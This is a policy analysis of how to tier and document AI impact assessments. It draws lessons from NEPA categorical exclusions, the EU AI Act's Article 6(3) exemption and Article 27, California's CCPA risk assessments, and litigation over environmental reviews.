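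Once the exclusion exists, staff check each new project for extraordinary circumstances, such as a rare bird on the route. Under the 2026 guidance, finding the bird doesn't automatically rule out the exclusion for that project, unless the agency's own procedures require it to. The agency can use the exclusion if it concludes that significant harm is unlikely, or if the builder moves the line to avoid the nests, but it should briefly record its reasons. Otherwise it has to write an environmental assessment or an impact statement.

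Since 2023 an agency has also been able to adopt another agency's exclusion unchanged. It must consult the agency that wrote the exclusion, tell the public and document the adoption, but it doesn't need a new substantiation record. The council runs a search tool covering more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies. In June 2026 the Department of Energy added two adopted Department of Agriculture exclusions to its *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures* (2026). An agency may keep using an adopted exclusion even after the original agency removes it, as long as the reasons for it still hold.

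### Speed, public comment and overuse

The earlier rules were stricter. They appear in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2010), which Scarlett rescinded.

| Question | 2010 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency invite public comment on a new exclusion? | Yes | No, but it may |
| Can it rely on past findings of no significant impact? | Only if monitoring or other information has confirmed them | Yes, with later data where available and appropriate |
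| What if it has little experience of the actions? | It may run demonstration projects and monitor their effects | No mention of demonstration projects |
| How often should it review old exclusions? | At least every seven years | No set interval |

The government's main argument for the new approach is speed. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026) describes it as "CE-first", meaning that agencies check for an exclusion first and save their analysis for projects that need it. In the most extreme cases, an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026). Delay can also harm the environment, for example when a solar farm is waiting for a permit.

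The Council on Environmental Quality's own 2010 guidance contains some of the best objections to exclusions. The Council warned that agencies could misuse them, making reviews worse, less open and harder for the public to take part in. It also noted that the public may know about extraordinary circumstances or combined effects that an agency has missed. Most agencies didn't routinely announce when they used an exclusion, so commenting on a proposed exclusion could be the public's only chance to object.

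The argument for speed is much stronger when an agency uses an exclusion than when it makes one. A comment period delays a new exclusion once, by perhaps two months, and the agency may then use that exclusion for hundreds of projects. An agency that wants to write dozens of exclusions would have many comments to answer, but a mistake in any one exclusion would affect many projects. The case for inviting comments is even stronger for AI, because regulators have little experience with it and the people affected are hard to find.

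The change in evidence may matter more than the loss of public comment. A finding of no significant impact is a forecast made before the project begins. Under the 2026 guidance, an agency that has forecast "no harm" 50 times and never checked the results could use those forecasts to support an exclusion, after which it would no longer have to make them. In 2010, it would have needed some confirmation that the harm hadn't occurred. The problem would be worse for an AI regulator, because the companies that wrote the past assessments would also benefit from the exclusion.

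Exclusions can also become outdated when the activities they cover change. The federal review of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers, relied on exclusions from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling became widespread. A fuller study might not have prevented the disaster, but the agency was applying conclusions about one kind of drilling to another. The council cited this case when it recommended regular reviews of exclusions. Scarlett also suggests revising them from time to time, but her examples of reasons to remove one are disuse, a change in the agency's powers, and actions that no longer come under NEPA, not the discovery that the excluded actions do harm.

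### When harm is rare but very expensive

Scarlett interprets "normally" in NEPA's definition of an exclusion as "considerably more often than not". She gives no percentage, so an agency could argue that 70% is enough. The 2010 guidance also used "normally" without a number, but it required agencies to consider whether many small effects could add up to a significant one.

Even a high percentage of harmless deployments would be a poor reason to exclude a category of AI, because the rare harms can be large. Suppose a category is harmless in 98% of cases but causes $5 million of harm in the other 2%. The expected harm is $100,000 per deployment. If a short assessment costs $2,000 and averts 10% of the harm, as in the earlier example, it averts an expected $10,000, so excluding the category would cost society a net $8,000 per deployment. A full assessment would cost $38,000 more and avert only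 another $15,000 of expected harm, so this category belongs in the middle tier.

The council's standard considers severity only in requiring that an effect be significant. Above that threshold, it ignores how large the effect is. If $50,000 of harm counts as significant, the standard treats a category that causes $50,000 of harm in 2% of cases the same as one that causes $5 million in 2% of cases. The expected harm in the first category is only $1,000 per case, and a short assessment would avert $100 of it.

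A better test compares the cost of a short assessment with the harm it would avert. If the assessment costs $2,000 and averts 10% of the expected harm, an exclusion saves money as long as the expected harm is below $20,000 per deployment. The largest share of harmful cases that a regulator can accept is then $20,000 divided by the harm in a bad case.

| Harm in a bad case | Largest acceptable share of bad cases | Harmless past cases needed as evidence |
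|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40% | 6 |
| $500,000 | 4% | 74 |
| $5 million | 0.4% | 748 |
| $50 million | 0.04% | about 7,500 |

The last column shows how many past deployments, all of them harmless, a regulator would need to be 95% confident that the true share is below the limit. A few successful pilots aren't nearly enough for the more dangerous categories. If 2% of deployments go badly wrong, there is still a 67% chance that 20 pilots all go well.

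The calculation assumes that deployments fail independently. If all 748 use the same model, one bad update could harm people in all of them, so a clean record is weaker evidence of future safety. Regulators should look for evidence from several products and be careful about exclusions that cover many users of the same product.

The first row also shows a limit of the method. It would exclude a category that causes $50,000 of harm in a third of cases, because a short assessment would avert too little of that harm to justify its cost. That may be a good reason not to require an assessment, but the category may still need regulating, and a ban, a technical standard or strict liability might work better.

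A good check for extraordinary circumstances can make an exclusion acceptable when the category alone is too risky. In the $5 million example, the check would have to catch about four out of five bad cases in advance to cut their share from 2% to 0.4%. Deployers will carry out the check under time pressure, so the circumstances should be facts they can easily see, such as whether children use the system. A vague criterion such as "unusual risk to users" would catch fewer cases because deployers could interpret it to suit themselves.

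### Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act

Legislatures also write exclusions themselves. Congress has written so many under NEPA that the inventory in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* fills about 30 pages. The evidence requirements in the 2010 guidance didn't apply to these exclusions.

The EU's version, Article 6(3) of the AI Act, exempts some systems that are on the Act's list of high-risk uses but have little influence on decisions. A developer can claim the exemption if it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026).

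| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
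| A preparatory task | Finding legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

A system has to meet only one condition to qualify for an exception, and the developer doesn't have to assess separately whether the system is risky. However, the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. The system's task itself has to be minor, so requiring a person to approve the output isn't enough to qualify.

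Nobody had to produce a record showing that these four kinds of task are normally harmless. The article rests on the theory that a system can't do much harm if it doesn't materially influence a decision. This is convincing for sorting applications by grade, but less so for search, which the Act gives as an example of a preparatory task. If an official searches a claimant's file and the tool misses a doctor's letter, the official may reject the claim without knowing the letter exists. The Commission's example of a visa filing tool qualifies only if the tool doesn't hide documents, but a search tool that shows ten of 200 results hides the other 190 in practice.

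A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk and can't be exempted. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions might qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The hiring screen with 30,000 applicants wouldn't qualify either, because it predicts how well each applicant would do the job. Profiling works like an extraordinary circumstance under NEPA, except that the developer can't keep the exemption by arguing that harm is unlikely.

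The Commission also addresses developers who divide a product into harmless-looking parts. For example, one module might extract facts from CVs, another search them for relevant experience and a third book interviews with the candidates found. Each might qualify for exclusion alone, but if together they materially influence who gets a job, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together. The council's 2026 guidance, by contrast, lets agencies combine several exclusions to cover one project, though they should document in a single determination that the whole project is unlikely to have significant effects.

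A product's marketing can matter as much as its software in determining whether it is high-risk. If a vendor advertises a document search tool for any business task and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would consider those uses part of the tool's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure shows a manager using the product to compare job applicants. The rule gives vendors a reason to describe their products precisely, but it could also make many general-purpose assistants high-risk because their brochures are vague.

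### The dispute over registration

Before a developer puts an exempted system on the market, it must write an assessment that covers the system's purpose, why it is on the high-risk list, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why it doesn't profile people. Authorities can ask to see this document at any time. They can also reclassify the system and fine the developer if it chose the wrong class to avoid the rules.

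The exemption removes the high-risk duties of everyone who uses the product, including the duty of public bodies to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. A vendor can therefore relieve hundreds of public bodies of that work by signing one document. The vendor has a strong commercial reason to sign, because a product is easier to sell without extra paperwork.

Developers must register exempted systems in an EU database, so that outsiders can at least find them. In November 2025, to save companies money, the European Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in a joint opinion in January 2026. Legislators kept the requirement, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI removed from the form the summary of the developer's reasons for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available.

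Keeping the registration was the more important decision. Without it, a journalist or a rival company would have no list of exempted systems, and regulators would have to find them through complaints or inspections. But dropping the summary saves very little, because the developer still has to write the full assessment, and the summary would have been a few sentences taken from it. The entry will show that a vendor considers its product a "preparatory task", but not why. US federal agencies will have to explain their decisions more openly than European vendors, because they must publish a summary when they decide that a presumptively high-impact use isn't high-impact.

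The Commission can add to the four conditions or change them without new legislation. It could use the entries to see which condition developers claim most often, and ask for a sample of the full assessments to check whether developers interpret that condition too generously.

### A draft exclusion for the document search

An exclusion for the 50-person firm's document search could combine the best parts of both systems. As under NEPA, a regulator would decide once, on published evidence, that the category is safe. As in the EU, certain facts would cancel the exclusion automatically. The text could read:

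> An organisation may use an AI tool to find, quote and summarise its own documents for its own staff without writing an impact assessment, if it keeps to the limits below and no cancelling circumstance applies.

The organisation would have to keep to six limits:

1. Only staff use the tool, and no more than 1,000 of them.
2. The tool shows people only documents that they already have permission to open.
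3. The tool can't search personnel, medical or disciplinary files.
4. Every answer links to the passages it is based on.
5. The tool doesn't score people, rank them or make recommendations about them.
6. The tool can't send, change or delete anything.

The limits on permissions and personnel files overlap on purpose. A firm may have left its salary spreadsheet in a folder that everyone can open, without noticing because nobody looked there. An AI search would find it in seconds without breaking any permission. The links to original documents let staff check the answers, which makes a wrong summary less dangerous.

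The cap is 1,000 staff because the evidence would initially cover only small and medium-sized organisations. The regulator could raise it later if larger organisations had equally good results.

To gather evidence, the regulator could borrow the idea of demonstration projects from the 2010 guidance. If the worst realistic outcome is a leak of medical or disciplinary records that causes $500,000 of harm, the regulator would need at least 74 deployments without such a leak. It should recruit more, perhaps 300 firms for a year, because some will drop out and many will use the same few products. If none of 300 firms had a serious leak that year, and their results were independent, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true share of firms with such a leak in a year is below 1%. The sample should include dental practices and builders as well as software companies, whose files are probably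 better organised.

Firms may not notice leaks, so the regulator shouldn't rely only on them to report leaks. It could place dummy files in restricted folders and have a test user without permission search for them. It could also cite experts in computer security, the US budget office's treatment of internal search as a routine use, and the EU's treatment of search as a preparatory task. Under the council's 2026 guidance, that supporting evidence might be enough on its own. But it doesn't measure what happened to people after firms installed the tools, so here it should only support the trial's results.

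Any of the following circumstances would cancel the exclusion:

- Managers use the tool to help decide about someone's job, pay or discipline.
- Staff rely on its answers where a mistake could injure someone, for example to find a drug dose or the load limit of a crane.
- The documents include case files on patients, children or benefit claimants.
- The tool has shown someone a document that they had no permission to open.
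- The tool supplies information to another system that helps make decisions about people.

The firm would then have to write a short assessment before continuing that use, unless it could remove the problem, for instance by taking patient files out of the search. Unlike a US agency, it couldn't keep the exclusion by deciding for itself that harm was unlikely. Some firms would have to spend $2,000 on an assessment and find no problem. But the rule would be easy to apply, and the cost would give firms a reason to keep sensitive files out of the tool.

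The list of circumstances should stay short. The council advised in 2010 that an agency that needs a long list to make an exclusion safe should reconsider whether the exclusion is appropriate. A firm with 50 employees is also unlikely to check 30 circumstances properly.

To use the exclusion, the firm would record the product, the date and its answers on the limits and circumstances in an internal register. Each entry might take ten minutes. If similar exclusions covered all 156 of its deployments a year, the entries would take 26 hours, compared with 78 hours for half-hour screenings. A regulator could also sample the entries later.

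None of the other three deployments could use this exclusion, because customers use the online shop's chatbot, the hiring screen ranks people, and the fraud system makes recommendations about claimants. The document search could also lose the exclusion if the vendor added a feature that let it send emails. The firm would then have to turn that feature off or write an assessment, however good the tool's record had been.

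The ban on using the tool for personnel decisions would be the hardest part to enforce. Even without access to personnel files, a manager could ask the tool who had been ill most often last spring, and it might find the answer in ordinary emails. The firm could detect this by reading the search logs, but then it would be monitoring everything its staff looked up. A warning on the search page and a written rule for managers would be less intrusive, though easier to ignore.

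## Setting what each tier must write and publish, and preventing boilerplate

The 50-person firm's document search needs only a ten-minute register entry. The hiring screen, the fraud system and the chatbot need longer documents, and if the law requires only "an assessment", organizations will write whatever is easiest to produce. The law therefore has to specify which facts each document must contain, who receives it and how much of it the public can see.

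### What the EU and California ask for

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act contains the list for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the amended text, a deployer must describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
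4. the specific risks of harm to them, given what the developer has disclosed;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

The benefits agency could complete all six parts for its fraud system without giving an error rate. It would have to name the affected groups and list the risks, but not count the people in those groups or test how often the risks occur. Article 27 also doesn't require the agency to compare alternatives or conclude whether the system is worth using. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model template. The AI Office, which has to write the official template, could ask for numbers under the third and fourth headings.

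California requires a business to reach a conclusion by weighing the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, the business, other stakeholders and the public. Morgan Lewis counts nine categories of information in the report. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, the business must also describe possible harms and their sources and causes, and the rules give discrimination and economic loss as examples. But these are privacy rules, so they are a poor fit for a ranking that is merely inaccurate and deprives people of jobs at random.

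California's rules are also stricter about who takes part. Employees whose work includes the data processing must contribute to the assessment, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026). For a hiring screen, that would probably include the recruiters, who know whether anyone opens the low-ranked applications. The report must give the names and positions of the people who reviewed and approved it, according to the legal blog Workplace Privacy Report. The proposed rules exempted lawyers who only gave legal advice, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for CCPA's Proposed Article 10 Risk Assessments and Certification Mandates*.

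### Three documents of different lengths

An AI law could combine the EU's questions about people and complaints with California's requirement for a conclusion and signatures, and also require test results. If a full assessment takes 100 hours and costs $40,000, as in the earlier examples, each hour costs $400. A $2,000 short assessment would then take five hours, enough for one small test and about three pages.

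| Question | Screening record (one page) | Short assessment (up to 3 pages) | Full assessment (up to 15 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the use? | Product, version, vendor, and the task or decision | The same | The same, plus each step from input to decision |
| Whom does it affect? | People per year, and the source of that number | The same, plus groups likely to fare worse | The number of people in each group |
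| What could go wrong? | Worst realistic outcome for one person | Likeliest harms, and how many people each could reach | The same, with evidence from similar deployments |
| How often does it go wrong? | No test | One test on about 100 real cases | Tests on the deployer's own cases, for each group |
| What are the alternatives? | Not required | Not required | At least two, one of them without AI |
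| Who catches errors? | Who sees the output before it takes effect | The same, plus how to complain | The same, plus time per case and power to overrule |
| What is the conclusion? | The tier, and the fact it depends on | Go ahead, change or stop | The same, plus the error rate at which use will stop |
| Who signs? | Project owner and someone with no stake in the project | The same | The same, plus a senior executive |

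A landlord who uses software to prioritize tenants' repairs could fill in the screening record in half an hour. The worst realistic outcome might be that a tenant goes a week without heating in January. If the landlord chose the lowest tier because a caretaker reads every request the same day, the record would have to say so, and an inspector could then ask the caretaker whether it was true.

The EU's registration form for systems that developers consider exempt is a useful starting point because it is short. It covers the developer, the product, its purpose, its market status and the legal condition for the exemption. For an inspector, the most important entry in a screening record is the specific fact that justifies the tier, such as the caretaker's daily reading.

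The online shop's chatbot belongs in the middle tier. Under the earlier assumptions, a short assessment would cost $2,000 and avert $10,000 of expected harm. Staff could spend half of the five hours checking 100 of the chatbot's past answers against the shop's refund policy. If four were wrong, the shop would report an error rate of about 4% in the assessment, a rough figure but more useful than a promise of accuracy.

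### What to publish, file and keep

Under Article 27, the deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. Banks and insurers don't have to register, so only the regulator sees their assessments. Police, migration and border agencies register in a closed section of the database, without the summary. This protects investigations, but an asylum seeker's lawyer can't find out which risks the agency identified.

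California's regulator receives much less. According to Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025), a business files a contact name, the period covered, the number of assessments, whether they addressed personal information, an attestation and the submitter's name. The business keeps the assessments themselves for as long as the processing lasts or for five years after completing them. Francis and Gluck (2025) explain in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that the business must hand over full reports if the regulator or the state's attorney general asks. An earlier draft gave businesses 10 business days to hand over an "unabridged" assessment, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Risk Assessment Regulations*.

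Under California's system, a company that writes 12 careful assessments and one that copies the same page 12 times both report the number 12. The regulator can still ask for the reports, but the filing doesn't help it decide whom to ask. An AI law could require more as the stakes rise:

| Tier | Published | Filed with the regulator | Kept for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | Register entry |
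| Screening record | Nothing, unless the deployer claims that a listed high-risk use is low-risk | The whole page in that case; otherwise nothing | The page |
| Short assessment | One paragraph with the use, the number of people, the error rate and a contact | The same paragraph | The assessment and test results |
| Full assessment | The text, apart from narrow redactions | The full text | Test data, logs and earlier versions |

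Deployers will have some good reasons to redact information. If the benefits agency published the exact signs its software looks for, fraudsters could avoid them. But it could publish the share of flagged claimants who turned out to be innocent without helping anyone cheat. Vendors may also want to protect their software's design, which an applicant doesn't need to know. The law should list the few things a deployer can withhold and always require it to publish its error rates.

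Regulators can feasibly read the full assessments. If deployers filed 10,000 a year, at 15 pages each and two minutes a page, reading them would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. Checking their accuracy would take much longer, so inspectors could check only a sample.

### Writing the shared part once

Deployers could avoid repeating the same analysis by building on a shared study, as tiered reviews under NEPA build on a programmatic one. Zapatka and Landau calculated how long each type took for low-carbon energy projects:

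| Type of review | Median days from start to decision |
|---|---|
| Standard EIS (full statement) | 1,087 |
| Programmatic EIS | 914 |
| Tiered EIS | 593 |
| Standard EA (shorter assessment) | 421 |
| Tiered EA | 734 |

A tiered EIS was 494 days faster than a standard one, not counting the programmatic review. If an agency did a programmatic review for only one project, the two steps would take 1,507 days at the median, which is 420 more than a standard EIS. With two projects, the reviews would take about as long as two standard EISs (2,100 days against 2,174). This comparison is rough, because calendar days don't measure staff time and an agency can work on several reviews at once.

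By contrast, the median tiered EA took 313 days longer than the median standard EA. Zapatka and Landau suggest that tiering saves time when it lets an agency write an EA for a project that would otherwise need an EIS. That would save 353 days, and it makes sense that such projects would be harder than the average EA. But the data don't show which tiered EAs replaced an EIS. Tiered EAs also took longer than tiered EISs, which is odd because EISs are supposed to be more thorough. The samples are small and the durations overlap a lot, so more data could easily change the estimated savings.

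The case for sharing is stronger for AI, because one product can have far more customers than a federal programme has projects. Sharing cut the earlier estimate for 500 hiring deployments from 50,000 hours to 15,280, assuming that each of four vendor studies took 70 hours. Vendors that have to test many kinds of job might need 700 hours per study, but the total would still be 17,800.

The vendor and the employer could divide the work as follows:

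| Subject | Vendor's study, written once | Employer's supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the vendor trained and tested the product on | How the employer's applicants differ |
| Jobs | Jobs and languages tested | Jobs and languages in this deployment |
| Errors | Error rates for each group in the vendor's tests | Error rates on the employer's past applications |
| Cut-off | How errors change as the cut-off rises | The chosen cut-off, and how many people fall below it |
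| Oversight | What the product shows recruiters | Who reads applications, and for how long |
| Combined effect | Whether the same people rank low with many employers | Not required |

Vendors of high-risk products in the EU will already have much of this material, because their technical documentation must cover accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable sources of discrimination and the necessary human oversight. Article 27 lets a deployer rely on a developer's existing impact assessment "in similar cases", but doesn't define "similar". Vendors should therefore state the limits of their studies. If a study covers warehouse jobs in English and an employer wants to rank nurses in Polish, the employer should have to test that use itself.

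The developer of the underlying language model can contribute less. EU law requires the developer to tell vendors which tasks the model is for, which uses the developer permits, and where the training data came from, among other things. The minimum list doesn't include how accurately the model ranks job applicants. Developers of openly released models don't have to give vendors any of the listed information unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

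A serious weakness of shared studies is that one vendor's mistake can end up in the assessments of a hundred employers. Employers should link to the vendor's study rather than copy it, so that a correction reaches all of them. Linking also helps reviewers see what each employer has added.

### Why assessments fill with standard text

Boilerplate is text that would read the same whatever the facts. A hundred employers can reasonably describe the same product in the same words, but it is a problem when they use the same words for facts that differ between them, such as how many applications a recruiter reads.

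Government agencies often write too much because they fear lawsuits. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) says they often produce environmental impact statements that are far too long, sometimes over a thousand pages, although courts care more about clarity and sound analysis than length. Officials may have to defend leaving out a minor effect, such as noise, but are unlikely to be sued for including it.

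Companies have a different reason to be vague. If an employer writes that its software wrongly rejects 3% of applicants, a rejected applicant's lawyer can quote the number. Writing that "the system may occasionally produce inaccurate results" gives the lawyer almost nothing, and it can't turn out to be wrong because it is true of every AI system.

Consultants and templates spread the same text across companies. A consultant who has written 40 assessments can deliver the next one faster by reusing an old paragraph, and the client may never know. FTI Consulting's *California Consumer Privacy Act* advises businesses to adopt "a single standardized risk assessment template" and to route it through software that records reviewers and dates. This is a sensible way to make sure nobody skips a question, but if the template also contains sample answers, busy staff will tend to leave them in.

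Standard headings are useful, though. Zapatka and Landau found that one agency discusses effects on scenery under "Visual Resources", others under "Aesthetics" and another under "Scenic Resources", which makes it hard to compare their reviews. A good template should set the questions and their order, and leave the answers blank.

Finally, many people who write these assessments expect nobody to read them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* similarly argues that businesses will probably put more resources into a cybersecurity audit report if they know a senior executive will receive it. The agency originally wanted the report to go to the board, but businesses objected. Sending it to an executive is better than having no reader, but an executive may share the company's interest in good news. A regulator or a journalist would be harder to satisfy with vague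 text.

### Rules against vague text

Colorado's privacy rules require an assessment to be a "genuine, thoughtful analysis", according to the ANA's *Data Risk Assessments* (2024). A company can claim its analysis was thoughtful, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise.

California's ban on generic purposes is easier to enforce because an inspector can quickly tell a generic purpose from a specific one. Kegler Brown notes that a business can't give its purpose as "to improve our services". Workplace Privacy Report gives "to provide personalized product recommendations based on browsing history and purchase patterns" as an acceptable example. However, the rule does little to prevent vagueness in the rest of the report. An employer could give its purpose as "to rank applicants for warehouse jobs by predicted performance" and still be vague about errors.

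The cybersecurity audit rules bar auditors from basing their findings mainly on what managers tell them, so a claim that a safeguard works needs other evidence. The same approach would work for AI, where a law could require every safety claim to cite a test, a log or a named record.

The regulator also dropped a proposed duty to explain why any item left out from a long list didn't apply. Businesses had complained about the work, and the duty would probably have produced pages of filler. Without it, though, an author can leave out an item that does apply but is awkward to discuss. For AI, a compromise would be to require an explanation only when the author leaves out one of a few serious dangers, such as losing a home or being injured.

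### What page limits have changed

In 2023, Congress set page limits for environmental reviews. Zapatka and Landau compared energy reviews from before and after the law, counting 500 words as a page. The median environmental impact statement fell from 260 pages to 212, and the mean from 317 to 269. Environmental assessments stayed about the same length, probably because most were already short enough, and 83% of those finished after the law took effect met the 75-page limit.

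EISs did much worse. Only 32% were within the normal limit of 150 pages. Another 33% were between 150 and 300 pages, which the law allows only for extraordinarily complex projects, and 35% were longer than 300. Some of these reviews began before the limits existed, so compliance may improve.

It isn't clear how much reading the limits have saved. They don't apply to appendices, and Zapatka and Landau didn't count those, so agencies may have moved text into them. The study also compares different projects before and after the law, and doesn't measure quality. An agency that has to cut 50 pages may well keep the standard paragraphs, because lawyers have already approved them, and remove the detailed local analysis instead.

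A page limit for AI assessments should therefore come with facts that the author can't cut. In the 15-page full assessment, for example, the error rates and the number of people in each group could go in a fixed table on the first page. Supporting data could be as long as necessary, provided every conclusion appears in the main text.

### Assessments drafted by AI

US agencies have started pilot programmes that use AI to help prepare impact statements, according to Saren. Saren argues that earlier deadlines and page limits encouraged this, because software can summarise data and draft text quickly. Similar tools exist for the EU's AI Act. Plutat offers one in *fundamental-rights-impact-assessment-eu-ai-act-art-27*, which can check whether a deployer needs an assessment and then draft it.

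An AI-drafted assessment could be better than one written by a tired official. AI can cover every required heading and flag inconsistencies, such as 30,000 applicants on page 3 and 20,000 on page 9. But it also makes plausible text very easy to produce, so a long, well-organised assessment may no longer show that anyone spent time on the subject.

AI can also make boilerplate harder to recognise. An old template might refer to "the system" and "relevant stakeholders", while a language model can fill in the employer's name, the job titles and a believable account of how recruiters review the ranking, which is still a guess if nobody has asked the recruiters. Saren recommends AI systems whose reasoning people can trace and audit, and human oversight at critical stages. A deployer could apply a simple version of this by letting AI draft anything but requiring a named employee to check each factual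 claim against its source.

Regulators can use the same technology to read assessments. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used language software to extract facts such as project type from the NEPA documents that Zapatka and Landau studied, and it was at least 90% accurate on the facts it targeted. With an error rate of up to one in ten, the software is accurate enough to choose which assessments an inspector should read first, but not to serve as the basis for a fine.

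### Five tests for a reviewer

A reviewer with no technical training can find most boilerplate by asking a few questions about each paragraph:

1. **Swap the name.** If you replace the hiring screen with the shop's chatbot, does any sentence become false?
2. **Reverse the claim.** Would any company ever write the opposite? Nobody writes that it takes fairness lightly.
3. **Look for the evidence.** Which record would show that the claim is wrong, and who has it?
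4. **Ask a participant.** Does the recruiter who uses the software recognise the description of the job?
5. **Find the consequence.** What will the deployer do differently because of this finding?

Swapping the name takes a minute and catches old-fashioned templates. It works much less well on AI drafts full of invented details, so a reviewer should also pick two or three specific claims and ask for the evidence.

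A regulator with many assessments on file can measure copying too. It would remove the template's questions and any quotations from the vendor's study, then count how many ten-word sequences in one employer's answers also appear in another's. A high count doesn't prove copying, because two employers may have the same safeguards. But if 60 employers describe their human oversight in identical words, an inspector should visit a few of them.

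### Rewriting a paragraph about the hiring screen

The following invented paragraph could appear in the large employer's assessment:

> We use an advanced AI solution to make our recruitment more efficient and fair. We have tested the system for bias, although it may occasionally produce inaccurate results. Our experienced recruiters provide appropriate human oversight, and we regularly monitor performance to ensure compliance with applicable law.

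If we replace "recruitment" with "customer service" and "recruiters" with "agents", the paragraph works equally well for the chatbot. It doesn't mention who tested the system, what they found or how many applications the recruiters read. A version with checkable claims, using invented results, might read:

> We will use version 4.2 of the ranking software for warehouse and delivery jobs, which attracted 30,000 applications last year. Recruiters will open the 1,000 highest-ranked applications. Nobody will read the other 29,000 unless the applicant asks. In March 2028 we ran the software on last year's applications. A recruiter who couldn't see the ranking read a random 240 of the 29,000 and would have interviewed six of those people. At that rate, the software would hide about 725 suitable applicants a year. People with a gap of more than a year in their work history sent 20% of the applications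 but made up 8% of the top 1,000. When we removed employment dates and reran the software, their share rose to 15%. We don't know what causes the remaining difference. The head of recruitment will repeat the 240-application check every six months. If it finds more than 12 people we would have interviewed, we will stop using the ranking.

An inspector could check nearly all of this. The software's logs would show how many applications the recruiters opened, and a second recruiter could read the same 240 applications. At five minutes each, that would take 20 hours, which fits within the 30 hours assumed for an employer's supplement.

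The estimate of 725 is imprecise because the sample of 240 included only six suitable people. The true number could plausibly be from about 300 to 1,600, and the assessment should include that range. Even 300 is a lot of people, and the employer might decide to have recruiters open 2,000 applications instead of 1,000.

Publishing the new version is also riskier for the employer, because a competitor that never ran the test has no embarrassing number to disclose and may look safer to applicants. The law could remove this advantage by requiring every employer above the threshold to run the same blind check and publish the result. An employer that reported 725 could then point to similar figures from other employers, and one that reported zero would attract an inspector's attention.

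## Lawsuits over weak assessments and lawsuits against the duty itself

The employer with the hiring screen could skip the blind check of low-ranked applications, save 20 hours of work and write that its recruiters provide "appropriate human oversight". Whether it gets away with this depends on who can sue it. Private groups do much of the enforcement under NEPA by suing agencies over weak assessments. Companies can also sue to overturn the duty to write assessments, and one such suit has already blocked a reporting duty in California.

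### What a NEPA suit can achieve

Congress wrote nothing into NEPA about lawsuits, but the courts soon allowed them. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, a federal appeals court threw out the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for applying the act, holding that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, treat this as the most important of the early rulings that let judges review environmental studies in detail.

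A challenger sues the agency, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on reviewing federal decisions. The challenger must show standing, meaning that the project would harm it or its members, so environmental groups typically add a few individuals who live near the site or use the land. *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2017), which studied suits from 2001 to 2015, found that these groups filed about 70% of the cases.

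A challenger can argue that the agency misused an exclusion, wrote an environmental assessment (EA) when it needed a full environmental impact statement (EIS), or left something important out of the document. In the opinions that dealt with an EIS, Adelman and Glicksman found disputes about alternatives in 73%, about the combined effects of several projects in 49%, and about safeguards in 31%. Judges decide nearly all of these cases from the agency's files, without a trial.

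If a challenger wins, the judge sends the study back to the agency and may cancel the approval or halt work until the agency fixes the problem. The challenger gets no money, and the court can't ban the project for being harmful.

The Smokey Project in California shows the whole sequence. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved thinning and controlled burning on about 7,000 acres to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in September 2013 over the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not adequately analyzed the owl's habitat or alternatives to the project, and stopped the work. The agency added the missing analysis, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court upheld the decision in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had begun in earnest, a fire of more than a million acres burned the whole site.

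This account comes from *The Procedural Hangover*, a report by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting. The group concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The case still illustrates why a court can't easily weigh the harm that a delay might cause. The judge could examine the agency's analysis of the owls but couldn't know what would burn while the agency improved that analysis.

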